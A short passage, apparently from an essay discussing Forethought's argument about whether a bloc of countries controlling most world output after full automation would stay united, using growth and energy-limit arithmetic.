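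Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The reply about ideology seems weaker, since countries that agree about democracy still quarrel over money and status. A reader of the essay questioned the reply about government, because a government's power over its richest citizens depends on everyone else, who may be poor and economically unnecessary after full automation.

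The growth arithmetic suggests another reply. If 26 members left the bloc early, the 49 outsiders, still trading with one another, would outgrow them. The bloc's members therefore have good reason to stay together until the outsiders have become small, and by then there may be too little growth left for a second round. Under Forethought's equation, a bloc that starts with 51% of world output passes 99% only after total output has grown more than 1,200-fold, but the energy limit described earlier allows about 500-fold. Unless machines became much more efficient or industry moved into space, the bloc would reach that limit with about 98% of world output, and no faction within it could then repeat the process by growth alone.
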